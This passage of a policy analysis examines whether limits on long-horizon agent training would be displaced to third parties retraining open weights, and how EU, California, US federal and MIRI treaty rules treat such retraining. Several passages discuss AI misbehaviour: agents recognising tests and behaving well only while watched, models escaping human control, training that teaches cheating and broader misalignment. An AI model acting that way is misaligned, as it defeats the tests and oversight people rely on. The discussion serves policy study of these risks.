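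Several analyses have measured how far such replacements trail the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI uses its own general index. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of task a model can complete. Lambert (2026), in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, counts the days between Claude Opus 4.5 and the first open model that Lambert judges to work as a general agent in a coding harness. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers cybersecurity. A UK government estimate, reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), puts the lag in that field at four to seven months.

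| Source | What it compares | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model on December 3 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best US open model (Amazon Ergo) on December 3 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | 4.4 months |
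| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Lambert | General coding agent | 204 days |

These figures exclude models that closed developers have not released, so the real lag is longer. They also don't show how unevenly the frontier moves. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to an average gap of 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

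The trend is unclear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap between open and closed models had widened slightly since October 2025. In Mozilla's analysis, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, but few trends in this field have held steady for that long.

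The gap is wider on the longest tasks. Zhao reports in *As Fable 5 Is Withdrawn Worldwide, GLM 5.2 Nears Opus 4.8*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, that GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 75.1. On SWE-Marathon, a harder coding benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 13 and Opus scored 26. A replacement that looks equal on ordinary work may therefore fall well short on the work that a training-objective limit is meant to restrict.

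If only one open-weight developer withheld agent training, what is available would barely change. The two open leaders in Raschka's comparison are 84 days apart, so if Moonshot had published its model without agent training, users of open weights could have switched to Ergo and lost less than three months of progress, or even less with another Chinese model. If only one closed developer withheld agent training, its customers could still use the other closed agents. The displacement argument is therefore strongest against a limit that one company adopts alone, for reasons that have little to do with fine-tuning.

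### Who trains an agent instead of buying one

If all the leading developers held back, nobody could simply switch from one to another, and the number of other companies able and willing to do the training would matter much more. Some companies already do this training. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, fell from about 50% to minus 50% in the first half of 2026. Customers were using its agents far more, and it was renting the models behind them. In August Harvey released its own model, trained from Kimi K3, and its margin turned positive after that and other changes. Decagon, which handles customer queries, now sends 80% of them to its own models. Abridge is building a medical model on Nvidia's open weights.

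In *Rethinking RL as a Service and the Position of RL Infrastructure*, Wang (2026) argues that most companies have no good reason to train a custom model. A better closed model appears every few weeks, and a customer can usually gain more by switching to it and adjusting the harness than by training. Custom training is also slow, and an open model that starts out weaker may still be weaker after it. Wang allows two exceptions: companies whose data are too sensitive to send to a model provider, and companies with so much traffic that a smaller model of their own would save a lot of money.

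The more a company uses its own agent, the sooner it recovers the cost of training it. In the earlier estimates, an agent training run cost about $131,000 in computing, including failures, and buying practice tasks would add at least $320,000. A company that saves $500,000 a month by using its own agent recovers that $451,000 in less than a month, but one that saves $20,000 a month needs almost two years, by which time the agent will be long out of date.

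The work around a training run can cost much more than the run itself. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the final run for the legal model built by Thomson Reuters, the legal and news publisher, took less than $450,000 of computing, but the two-year project cost about $40 million and involved roughly 30 scientists and engineers. The model handles only 5% to 10% of the AI work in the company's legal assistant, and closed models and smaller ones do the rest. Anthropic similarly told investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks.

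Surveys also suggest that many more developers use open weights than change them. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models, but the share of projects that reached production was 12 percentage points lower with open models than with closed ones. About 18% reported difficulty with fine-tuning or customising.

This evidence suggests that most firms won't train their own agents, but a limit could still fail because one company that retrains a model can sell the agent to everyone else or publish its weights, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-3. If the leading developers stopped supplying agents, the firms that now see no point in training would become that company's customers. Wang's argument relies on better closed models arriving every few weeks, and a shared limit would slow their arrival. The number of firms that train agents today is therefore a poor guide to how good the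 best third-party agent would be under a shared limit.

Agent training may also get easier for third parties, because they could use one open agent to help train the next. Zhao's article reports that GLM-5.2 scored 34.3 on PostTrainBench, a test of how well an agent can train small models, compared with 37.2 for Opus 4.8 and 28.4 for GPT-5.5.

### How carefully these companies test

The displacement argument assumes that k is well above 1, but there is very little evidence on whether it is. Nobody seems to have surveyed the safety tests that companies run on agents built from other developers' weights. Paper Instruments' account of Ultramarine has sections on task design, the harness, sandboxing, training and results, but none on safety testing. Thomson Reuters had tests that could show whether its model was getting better at law and worse at other things, but these check quality rather than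 safety.

Skipping safety tests is risky because even harmless agent training can weaken a model's refusals. However, k compares the third party with the developer it replaces, and Paskov and colleagues' review showed that many original developers test little. If a small company takes over work from one of those developers, k may be close to 1. It could be lower if the company has a product to protect, as Cursor did when it monitored its training for cheating. The worry is more serious if one of the few developers that test extensively holds back and a company that runs no tests takes over the work.

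### Christiano's argument about undeveloped agents

The idea that restraint could make agents arrive suddenly owes much to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the group that METR later split off from. In 2023 he defended publishing information about what language-model agents could do. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models and, in his illustration, perhaps only millions on turning them into agents. He argued that if agents then proved valuable, investment would rise sharply and performance would jump. People often call this easy, unused progress an "overhang", and developing agents earlier would use some of it up.

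Christiano guessed that advancing AI by one day through better agents would give back about half a day later, and accepted any figure from 0 to 0.9. A later day would also be worth more, because researchers could study systems closer to the dangerous ones and governments would be paying attention. If c is the number of days regained and v is the value of a later day relative to one now, then

net gain from developing agents early = c × v − 1.

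Christiano thought a later day might be worth about twice as much as an earlier one for technical work. With v at 2, the net gain is zero when c is 0.5 and 0.8 days when c is 0.9. When c is 0.2, there is a net loss of 0.6 days. Christiano put the value of later days higher for policy work, which favours early development, but was still hesitant about deliberately speeding up agents.

Mozilla's figures show how large a stored-up jump might be. Suppose task length would normally double every 5.5 months, but every developer withheld agent training for two years while the underlying models kept improving. Adding all the missing training at once would then produce 4.4 doublings, taking an agent from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 21 hours. This is an upper limit, because part of the past trend came from agent training itself, and whoever added the training would have to build environments and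 find settings that others had not been working on. If the model were published, careless developers could start this training as soon as careful ones could.

Christiano's argument nevertheless gives little support to long-horizon outcome training. It concerned agents that people assemble from readable steps, with a harness that breaks a task into parts. Christiano thought building agents this way made them safer, and wanted to minimise training that optimises a whole system for its results. A developer that withheld outcome reward but worked hard on its harness would follow this advice quite closely, and would use up some of the overhang without breaking the limit.

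Commenters raised several objections at the time:

- The quickest way to build agents would be to train them on whole tasks in complicated environments, which would leave them hard to inspect. The industry has since moved largely in this direction, so early work on agents has brought less of the safety benefit Christiano hoped for.
- Work on agents now also produces skills and tools that speed up later agents. This reduces c, and could make it negative.
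- The argument assumes that the next jump in ability will not itself be catastrophic.

Christiano also doubted that a ban on reinforcement learning would be useful. A developer could get around it by training a model to imitate its own successes, or by having an agent plan its actions using a model that predicts rewards. A regulator would therefore have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it. Christiano thought a limit on the size of models would be easier to enforce.

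### What delay and a weaker start are worth

Supporters of restraint can accept that others will build agents and still think restraint is worthwhile. Frontier developers have the largest budgets, the most practice environments and the most experienced staff. If they stop training agents, the work passes to people with fewer resources and less experience, who start from a model with no agent training. The agents those people build will probably come later and do less, especially on long tasks. Their smaller failures may then reveal problems while they are still manageable. Frontier developers would also stop producing new agent runs for others to imitate.

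If researchers can only learn to oversee agents by studying capable ones, much of the time gained by the delay is wasted, and Christiano's point that later days are more valuable applies. But MONA and similar methods suggest that some of the research can be done on today's models.

Another reply is that the displacement argument can be self-fulfilling. One commenter on Christiano's post accepted that testing a dangerous design does little harm if somebody is about to build it anyway, but warned against every major laboratory building it because each expects the others to. A developer therefore needs evidence that rivals would do the agent training it withholds. In 2026 that evidence is strong if one developer holds back alone, because rival agents are already on sale, but much weaker if all the leading developers hold back, because nobody has yet built a frontier-level agent from a strong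 model without agent training.

### What a natural experiment would look like

A good test would compare two open-weight developers with similar models and customers, one of which left agent training out of a release for reasons unrelated to the market. A chip shortage, for example, would not qualify. For the next year, researchers would record the longest tasks that agents built by others on each model could complete, to see how much of the restraint's effect remained. They would also track where each developer's former agent users went, to estimate d, and what safety tests the replacement agents had passed, to get some evidence about k. Comparison with the developer that hadn't changed its policy would show how much of this would have happened anyway.

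No case appears to exist in which withholding agent training moved the work to less careful developers. The nearest is the withdrawal of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that Anthropic disabled the model worldwide on June 12, 2026, after the US government restricted foreign access. Developers and businesses around the world began to reconsider their dependence on American models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, launched GLM-5.2 a day after the shutdown, and its shares rose.

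The episode suggests that customers look for replacements quickly when an agent disappears. But GLM-5.2, a strong new competitor, launched at almost the same moment, so nobody can tell how much of the interest in it came from the withdrawal. Lambert thinks Z.ai brought the launch forward to take advantage of the mood. The withdrawal was also temporary, and it cut off access to a finished agent whose weights had never been public, so third parties had nothing to retrain.

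OpenAI's gradual closure of its fine-tuning service could help show where customers go when a developer withholds agent training, since it removes one route while others stay open. Researchers could ask the affected customers whether they moved their training to Microsoft, Amazon or Fireworks, downloaded open weights, or bought a newer model instead.

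## What laws and treaty drafts say about training someone else's model

None of the main laws and drafts on frontier AI restricts what a third party may reward a model for or how long the rewarded tasks may last. Most of them set thresholds based on the amount of computing used in training, and these are high enough that someone doing a modest agent-training run on open weights would usually have no duties under them.

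### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, which is roughly whoever develops the model and puts it on the European market under their own name. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

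If the original model took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, for example, a third party can add up to 10²⁴ FLOP before it becomes a provider. A third party that can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a fixed threshold instead. This is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original is a model "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes of every general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP otherwise. Oddly, a third party in this example that can't estimate the original figure becomes a provider after adding a thirtieth as much compute as one that can.

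The Commission set the main threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training on the same amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. The allowance therefore grows with the model. If an open model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a third party could add 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training without becoming a provider. That is more than three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk.

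A modifier that becomes a provider must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. If the original model was in the systemic-risk tier, the modifier must also notify the Commission, evaluate the modified model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". It also says that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The underlying standard is whether the change to the model is significant, which the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge says should be assessed case by case. The Nebius team raised a model's bug-fixing score from 11.4% to 39.0%, which is arguably a significant change in capability, however little computing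 it took. The Commission could therefore apply the standard to some small training runs without new legislation, although its FAQ suggests that it doesn't plan to.

### Responsibility for smaller changes

Below the one-third threshold, responsibility for a modified model seems to stay with the original provider. The law firm Orrick draws this conclusion in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), but sees an exception for a company that sells the modified model under its own name or trademark. If Orrick is right, the exception could cover many commercial agents that fall far below the threshold.

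The Commission holds those who make large changes to a model responsible for systemic risk, partly because the original provider can't reasonably foresee what those changes will do. The effects of smaller changes are presumably easier to foresee, so before the developer of a systemic-risk model publishes its weights, a regulator could expect it to anticipate agent training that takes little compute. The developer could do this with a worst-case fine-tuning test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

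When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, the company that owns the model may count as the modifier. The European Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor when the customer works through a web interface. In OpenAI's beta for GPT-5, the customer chose the tasks and calculated the reward, but OpenAI held the weights. If OpenAI counted as the modifier, the trained agent would fall within the original model's life cycle, and OpenAI's existing duties would cover it. This reasoning doesn't extend to someone who downloads open weights, because they control their own copy.

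EU law also gives developers a reason not to forbid retraining in their licences. Providers of open models outside the systemic-risk tier are exempt from several documentation duties, but only if their licence lets anyone modify the model freely. The Commission allows narrow safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to the public. A general ban on training the model as an agent would probably be too broad, and the developer would lose its exemption.

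### Which computing the EU counts

For reinforcement learning, it matters whether a rule counts the computing that generates attempts or only the computing that updates the model. For models outside the systemic-risk tier, the Commission counts the computing that contributes directly to changes in the parameters. For models in that tier, or to decide whether a model belongs there, it counts all the computing that contributed to the model's abilities. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly available.

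The guidelines don't mention rollouts by name, but rollouts resemble these samples. INTELLECT-2's workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as its trainer, so the broader definition would give a total about 5.5 times as high as one that counted only the trainer's updates.

Under both definitions, a developer can leave out the computing used for failed experiments that only taught its staff something, for training a separate reward model, for training a stronger model whose outputs its own model imitates, and for generating public data, if somebody else generated it. For example, a third party that turned a model into a capable agent by training it to imitate the public recordings behind OpenThoughts-Agent would count only its own training run.

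### Autonomy and enforcement in the EU

The EU rules come closest to addressing agency in their criteria for placing a model in the systemic-risk tier. The European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, and it has told businesses that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Providers of models in that tier must also consider autonomous abilities when they manage risk. These rules apply to what the finished model can do, and a developer could meet them with any training objective.

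Work on the systemic-risk criteria may be slow. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from February listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and postponed the criteria. The Commission has proposed amendments to the AI Act, but they mainly delay and simplify other parts of the Act, and the Commission's list of measures includes no change to the one-third rule.

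The Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, reports that the EU's AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions. In serious cases it can ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. That would end a hosted service, but people could still use weights they had already downloaded. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer AI Office guidance under which the duties of someone who modifies a model may also depend on who controls the resulting system.

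### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes the original run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The law treats reinforcement learning only as a kind of computing, so an operation used to train on outcome rewards counts the same as one used to train on predicting text.

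It is unclear how this applies to someone else's model. The definition of a frontier model seems to count the computing used for both the original training and later training. But most duties fall on a "frontier developer", a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold. A company that adds a small run to another developer's frontier model has not used that much itself, so it probably isn't a frontier developer. In that case, nobody would have to publish a new report for the modified frontier model.

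A company that qualifies must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. "Deploy" includes making a model available for others to modify, so publishing weights counts. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their risk assessments. The risks include a model that evades its developer's or user's control, which is close to what proponents of a training-objective limit fear, but the law does not restrict the training that might lead to it.

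To meet opponents' concerns, the California legislature excluded foundation models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue limit from $100 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and may need further legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. The legislature would have to adopt any change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

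### The derivative clause in SB 1047

An earlier California bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have made developers consider what others might do with their models. The legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and cost over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties.

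Below that level, the bill treated many altered copies as "derivatives" and gave the original developer duties concerning them. Before training began, the developer had to describe how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications. It also could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause mass casualties or comparable harm. The bill counted fine-tuning, removing safeguards and giving the model tools as modifications, so it covered both retraining a released model and adding a harness, the two main ways to turn it into an agent.

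The bill's derivative clause had a gap, apparently because of poor drafting. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded most third-party agent training. A model fine-tuned for less might still have counted as a derivative once somebody combined it with other software, such as a harness, because the bill listed such combinations separately.

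SB 53 dropped this approach. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the act calls for developers to identify and reduce risks but doesn't make them liable for what happens downstream.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The treaty draft from which Rahman took a reporting limit for chips has much stricter rules on training. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit training everywhere. No government has adopted it.

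The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, and lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play among the examples. It sets three thresholds:

| Computing in the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | The trainer needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited if the run is post-training |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

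Post-training means further training of a model after its pretraining. The draft also applies the term to any training of a model that existed before the agreement. Under the draft, people could keep using open models they had downloaded, but nobody could add more than 10²³ FLOP of training to one. That limit is 2% of the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train gpt-oss-120b. The EU's threshold for the same model would be about 17 times as high.

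MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the agreement's thresholds are deliberately cautious because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require. It gives four reasons for basing limits on compute: it roughly tracks a model's ability, it tracks the cost of training, regulators can measure it before a dangerous model exists, and they can check it by monitoring chips. MIRI accepts that the link to ability is imperfect and that much about the effect of compute in post-training is uncertain. It also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold every year, so a fixed threshold allows more capable models over time.

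The draft would also require training runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list, and this rule would cover reinforcement learning algorithms. The coalition's technical body could in principle use the list to exclude outcome reward on long tasks. But MIRI intends the rule to keep new discoveries out of large training runs, and would allow algorithms that existed before the agreement. GRPO has been public since 2024, so it would probably be on the list.

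Inspectors would still learn what a trainer was rewarding. MIRI's *Summary* would require anyone planning a monitored run to report its code, data and estimated compute, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve it. The code would normally contain the reward function and the limit on the number of steps. The technical body could pause the run or authorise special runs for purposes such as safety research. A developer could use that exception to test what others might do with its model.

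### US federal rules in late 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, 2026 (Skadden, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, 2026). The order relies on tests of ability instead of a compute threshold. Federal agencies must develop classified benchmarks for a model's skill at cyberattack and defence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered" (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

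A test of ability could in principle apply to a model that became dangerous through a small amount of retraining. But the executive order concerns cybersecurity, and an agent that manages projects for weeks might never meet its criteria. Participation is also voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that the order doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. A third party that retrains open weights doesn't have to show anyone the result. If the original developer takes part, the government sees the model before others have trained it, and would have to do its own fine-tuning to find out what abilities they could add.

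The government has stronger powers over exports, which it used ten days later to restrict foreign access to Claude Fable 5. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, from November 2026, describes another export rule. Since November 19, companies have needed licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule could stop a Chinese company from renting chips abroad to retrain a model, whatever behaviour the training would reward. It might not affect a small project, since 64 chips could supply the 44,400 GPU-hours estimated earlier in about a month. It also doesn't restrict an American company that runs the same training in the United States.

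### Two training runs under these rules

The first case is Cursor's Composer 2. Robinson estimates that Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot, which is nine times the EU's one-third threshold. The Commission would have to exclude about eight ninths of Cursor's computing, as rollouts or failed experiments, to bring it down to the threshold.

The second case is the agent-training run from the cost estimate, which took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 32 billion active parameters takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain on 15 trillion tokens, so the run adds about 0.2% to the pretraining compute. The table uses the same illustrative pretraining figure for Moonshot's base model, so Cursor's share comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

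| Rule | Composer 2 | Agent-training run |
|---|---|---|
| EU: a third of the original, here 10²⁴ FLOP | Nine times the threshold | 0.7% of the threshold |
| SB 53: 10²⁶, counting both developers' computing | 12% of the threshold | 3% of the threshold |
| SB 1047: 3 × 10²⁵ added to a covered model | Not covered, because the original is too small | Not covered, for the same reason |
| MIRI: monitored above 10²², post-training banned above 10²³ | 90 times the ban | Two-thirds of the monitoring threshold |

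Composer 2 might also belong in the EU's systemic-risk tier. The Commission counts the compute used to train any weights a developer starts from, which brings the illustrative total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It accepts estimates within 30%, so the true figure could be above or below the 10²⁵ threshold. In 2025, according to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office still assumed that no existing modification was large enough to put a modifier in this tier.

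The smaller run falls below every threshold. Together AI's training of DeepSWE, which nearly doubled the starting model's score on SWE-bench Verified, probably would too. If its roughly 100,000 attempts averaged 50,000 tokens each, the training took about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, an eighth of MIRI's monitoring threshold. Harmful changes in behaviour can take even less compute. Jose and Stastny took a model that had learned to cheat and made it more broadly misaligned in only 24 training steps.

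These rules therefore apply to companies that do most of a model's training themselves, and miss those that use little compute to add agency to a model that is nearly ready for it. Lowering the thresholds would catch more of the second group, but also a lot of harmless fine-tuning, because training a model to translate medical records can take as much compute as rewarding an agent for running a business.

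### How far a compute limit restricts task length

Longer attempts take more computing, so a compute limit also restricts the horizon indirectly. The worked example had 512,000 attempts and about 8 FLOP per active parameter for each token. At a given threshold, the longest average attempt is therefore

tokens per attempt = threshold / (8 × active parameters × 512,000).

This leaves out the extra work of referring back to earlier text, which would make the true lengths somewhat shorter.

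| Threshold | 32 billion active parameters | 3 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitoring | 76,000 tokens | 810,000 tokens |
| MIRI, post-training ban | 760,000 tokens | 8.1 million tokens |
| EU, one third of pretraining on 15 trillion tokens | 7.3 million tokens | 7.3 million tokens |

Both models reach the EU threshold at the same length, more than seven million tokens per attempt, because the threshold rises in proportion to the number of parameters. A limit that high would hardly restrict agent training today. MIRI's ban would have more effect on large models. Erdil and colleagues expected the hardest training tasks to average about half a million tokens by August 2026, and Cursor's attempts ran into the millions.

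But a trainer can make each attempt longer by using fewer of them. With 100,000 attempts, as in Together AI's run, every length in the table would be about five times greater, and a larger model could train on attempts of nearly four million tokens without breaking MIRI's ban. A trainer that switched to a model with a tenth of the active parameters could make the attempts ten times longer again under the same limit. To limit the horizon, a regulator would have to set a separate limit and inspect the training code to enforce it.

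## Tying training limits to the release of weights and fine-tuning access

A limit on training objectives binds only people whom somebody can inspect, refuse or punish, so its effect depends on who can train the model. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell, 2024) proposes combining such a limit, a ban on developers building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, with strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

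Their article in *Science* defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long period. In a September 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, Michael Cohen called reinforcement learning agents with long horizons the main example. He thinks that some planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent", but that nobody knows how to build those on purpose.

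Cohen and colleagues want a ban because they don't trust tests of such agents. An agent able to escape human control may recognise a test and behave well during it, and if the test gave it a real chance to escape, it might do so. Cohen expects that tricking agents into revealing themselves could work for years and then fail with the first agent that sees through the trick.

### Whether a released model is a controlled resource

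Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and production controls. The term "resources" could mean only chips and computing, Cohen's examples in the interview, or also include a model that someone else has already trained.

The main reason to include models is that a trained model retains the benefit of the computing used to train it. In the earlier example of an agent-training run, a regulator that watched only the third party's chips would see about 0.2% of the computing behind the finished agent. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, regulators can track which companies are scaling up pretraining because it uses so much computing and energy. Someone who downloads a pretrained model skips that stage.

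The article's test for banned agents supports the same reading. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the test as covering systems "trained with enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". The test applies to the system, whoever finished it, so the original developer's computing should count. A third party that added a small agent-training run to a large enough open model would then have built a banned agent, even though SB 53 would probably place no duties on that party. If a released model didn't count as required for building an agent because a determined developer could train another, no single shipment of chips would count either, and there would be almost nothing left to control.

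Cohen would exempt models trained only to imitate people from the ban, because their output stays close to what a person would produce, whatever their underlying ability. But Cohen accepted that someone might retrain such a model towards another goal and unlock superhuman ability, and wasn't sure how easy that would be. Under the proposal, a strong base model could therefore be legal to build and also be the most useful starting point for an illegal agent. Governments let companies make some chemicals but control who can buy them. The equivalent here would be to let developers train these models but restrict who gets the weights.

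In a discussion of SB 1047 with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said that developers shouldn't publish open models that have a substantial risk of causing critical harm. He compared publishing them for research to releasing pathogens into the wild so people can study them.

### Barnett's definition of a dangerous model

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of MIRI calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm itself or substantially help to develop a model that can. The term also covers any model that people could modify to do either, including by retraining it.

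By this definition, a strong base model is dangerous if other people could turn it into a dangerous agent, even if its developer never trained it as an agent. A limit on training objectives would then protect the public only while the developer kept the weights from anyone who might ignore the limit.

Barnett rates the release of such a model "almost impossible" to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it, so a government trying to stop its use would have to find and monitor very small clusters. Barnett gives developing the model the same rating, because a developer can't prove to other countries that it has deleted every copy. Ordinary training creates many copies on different chips, and the weights of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett would therefore rather prevent the training, which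 goes further than any rule on release, than rely on secure storage.

The definition needs a limit on how much modification counts. With enough computing power, a third party could replace everything a small model had learned, so any model could in principle become dangerous. A usable rule would have to specify a budget, as OpenAI did in its gpt-oss test, as well as the third party's data and skills.

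### Four release settings

The table compares what a training limit can achieve in four settings, from the most closed to the most open.

| Setting | What the limit controls | Who can enforce it | What they can reverse | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside training | All training of the model | The developer and its regulator | Access to the model | Outside research and customised products |
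| Hosted training with approved rewards | All training on the service | Every company that hosts the weights | Customers' access and trained copies | Research on rewards the host rejects |
| Weights shared with vetted parties | Training that recipients report honestly | The access programme, through contracts and audits | Membership, but not copies | Scrutiny by people outside the group |
| Published weights | Only the original developer's training | Authorities, against trainers they can find | Future releases only | Control over what others train |

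### No outside training

If a developer keeps the weights private and doesn't sell fine-tuning, the limit covers every training run on the model. Customers can still put the model in a harness and use it as an agent, but they can't train it by rewarding results.

A regulator needs access to the training code to check that the developer is keeping to the limit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that could provide this access. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants frontier labs to accept outside testing and evaluators who work inside the company. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the evaluators' access as "employee-like". With that access, an evaluator could read reward functions and caps on task length, which compute thresholds don't cover. Amodei's proposal would also let the government block risky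 training.

The developer can correct most mistakes in this setting by withdrawing or retraining the model, provided nobody has stolen the weights. But researchers can study only what the developer lets them see, and a customer that needs a specialist agent depends on the developer to build one. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that governments had done little about the limits on researchers. The EU's AI Act required developers to assess risks and test their models with simulated attacks, but didn't specify minimum conditions for outside research. British and American policy documents suggested access for researchers without requiring it.

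### Hosted training with approved rewards

A host can enforce a limit on its customers' training only if it knows what they are rewarding. In OpenAI's GPT-5 beta, the customer's server calculated the score, so OpenAI could not have checked the reward reliably. A host that approves rewards would have to run the scoring program itself or inspect its code. It would need to count actions across a whole attempt, including those in contexts the model had summarised and discarded. It would also have to check customers' supervised training data for recorded agent runs, because a model can learn much of the same ability by imitating them.

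The host can cancel a job, delete the trained copy and refuse to serve the customer again. It can't take back transcripts of the agent's work that the customer has saved, and the customer could use those to train another model. The rule also has to apply to every company with a copy of the weights, or customers will move to the most permissive one.

This setting preserves more competition than a ban on outside training, because customers can still build specialised products. But a host that sells its own agents could reject a rival's reward and call the decision a safety measure, so customers would need an independent body to hear appeals. The limits would also hinder safety researchers. To learn whether outcome reward on long tasks changes a model's goals, they have to train models with rewards that the host would normally refuse. A research exemption could allow this on the host's own machines.

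### Sharing weights with vetted parties

Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which a developer grants more access as it demonstrates more safety. Most models would stay openly available. If a frontier model exceeded an agreed safety threshold but had clear scientific value, credentialed researchers could download it through a verified-access programme. Özcan and colleagues cite dbGaP, an American archive of genetic data, and the UK Biobank, which give sensitive medical data only to approved users. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated system, without holding its weights. Developers would have to pay to run and monitor these programmes, and some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

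Once approved researchers have the weights on their own machines, they can train with any reward. The programme can require records and inspect laboratories, but it depends on the recipients' honesty between inspections. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading beyond a limited group, but says they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made further copies.

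The risk grows with the size of the group. If each of n recipients has a probability p of leaking the weights in any year, and the leaks are independent, then over t years

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t).

If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the weights each year, the chance of a leak within three years is 14% for a group of five and 78% for a group of 50. A programme large enough to replace open research might therefore only delay the weights becoming public.

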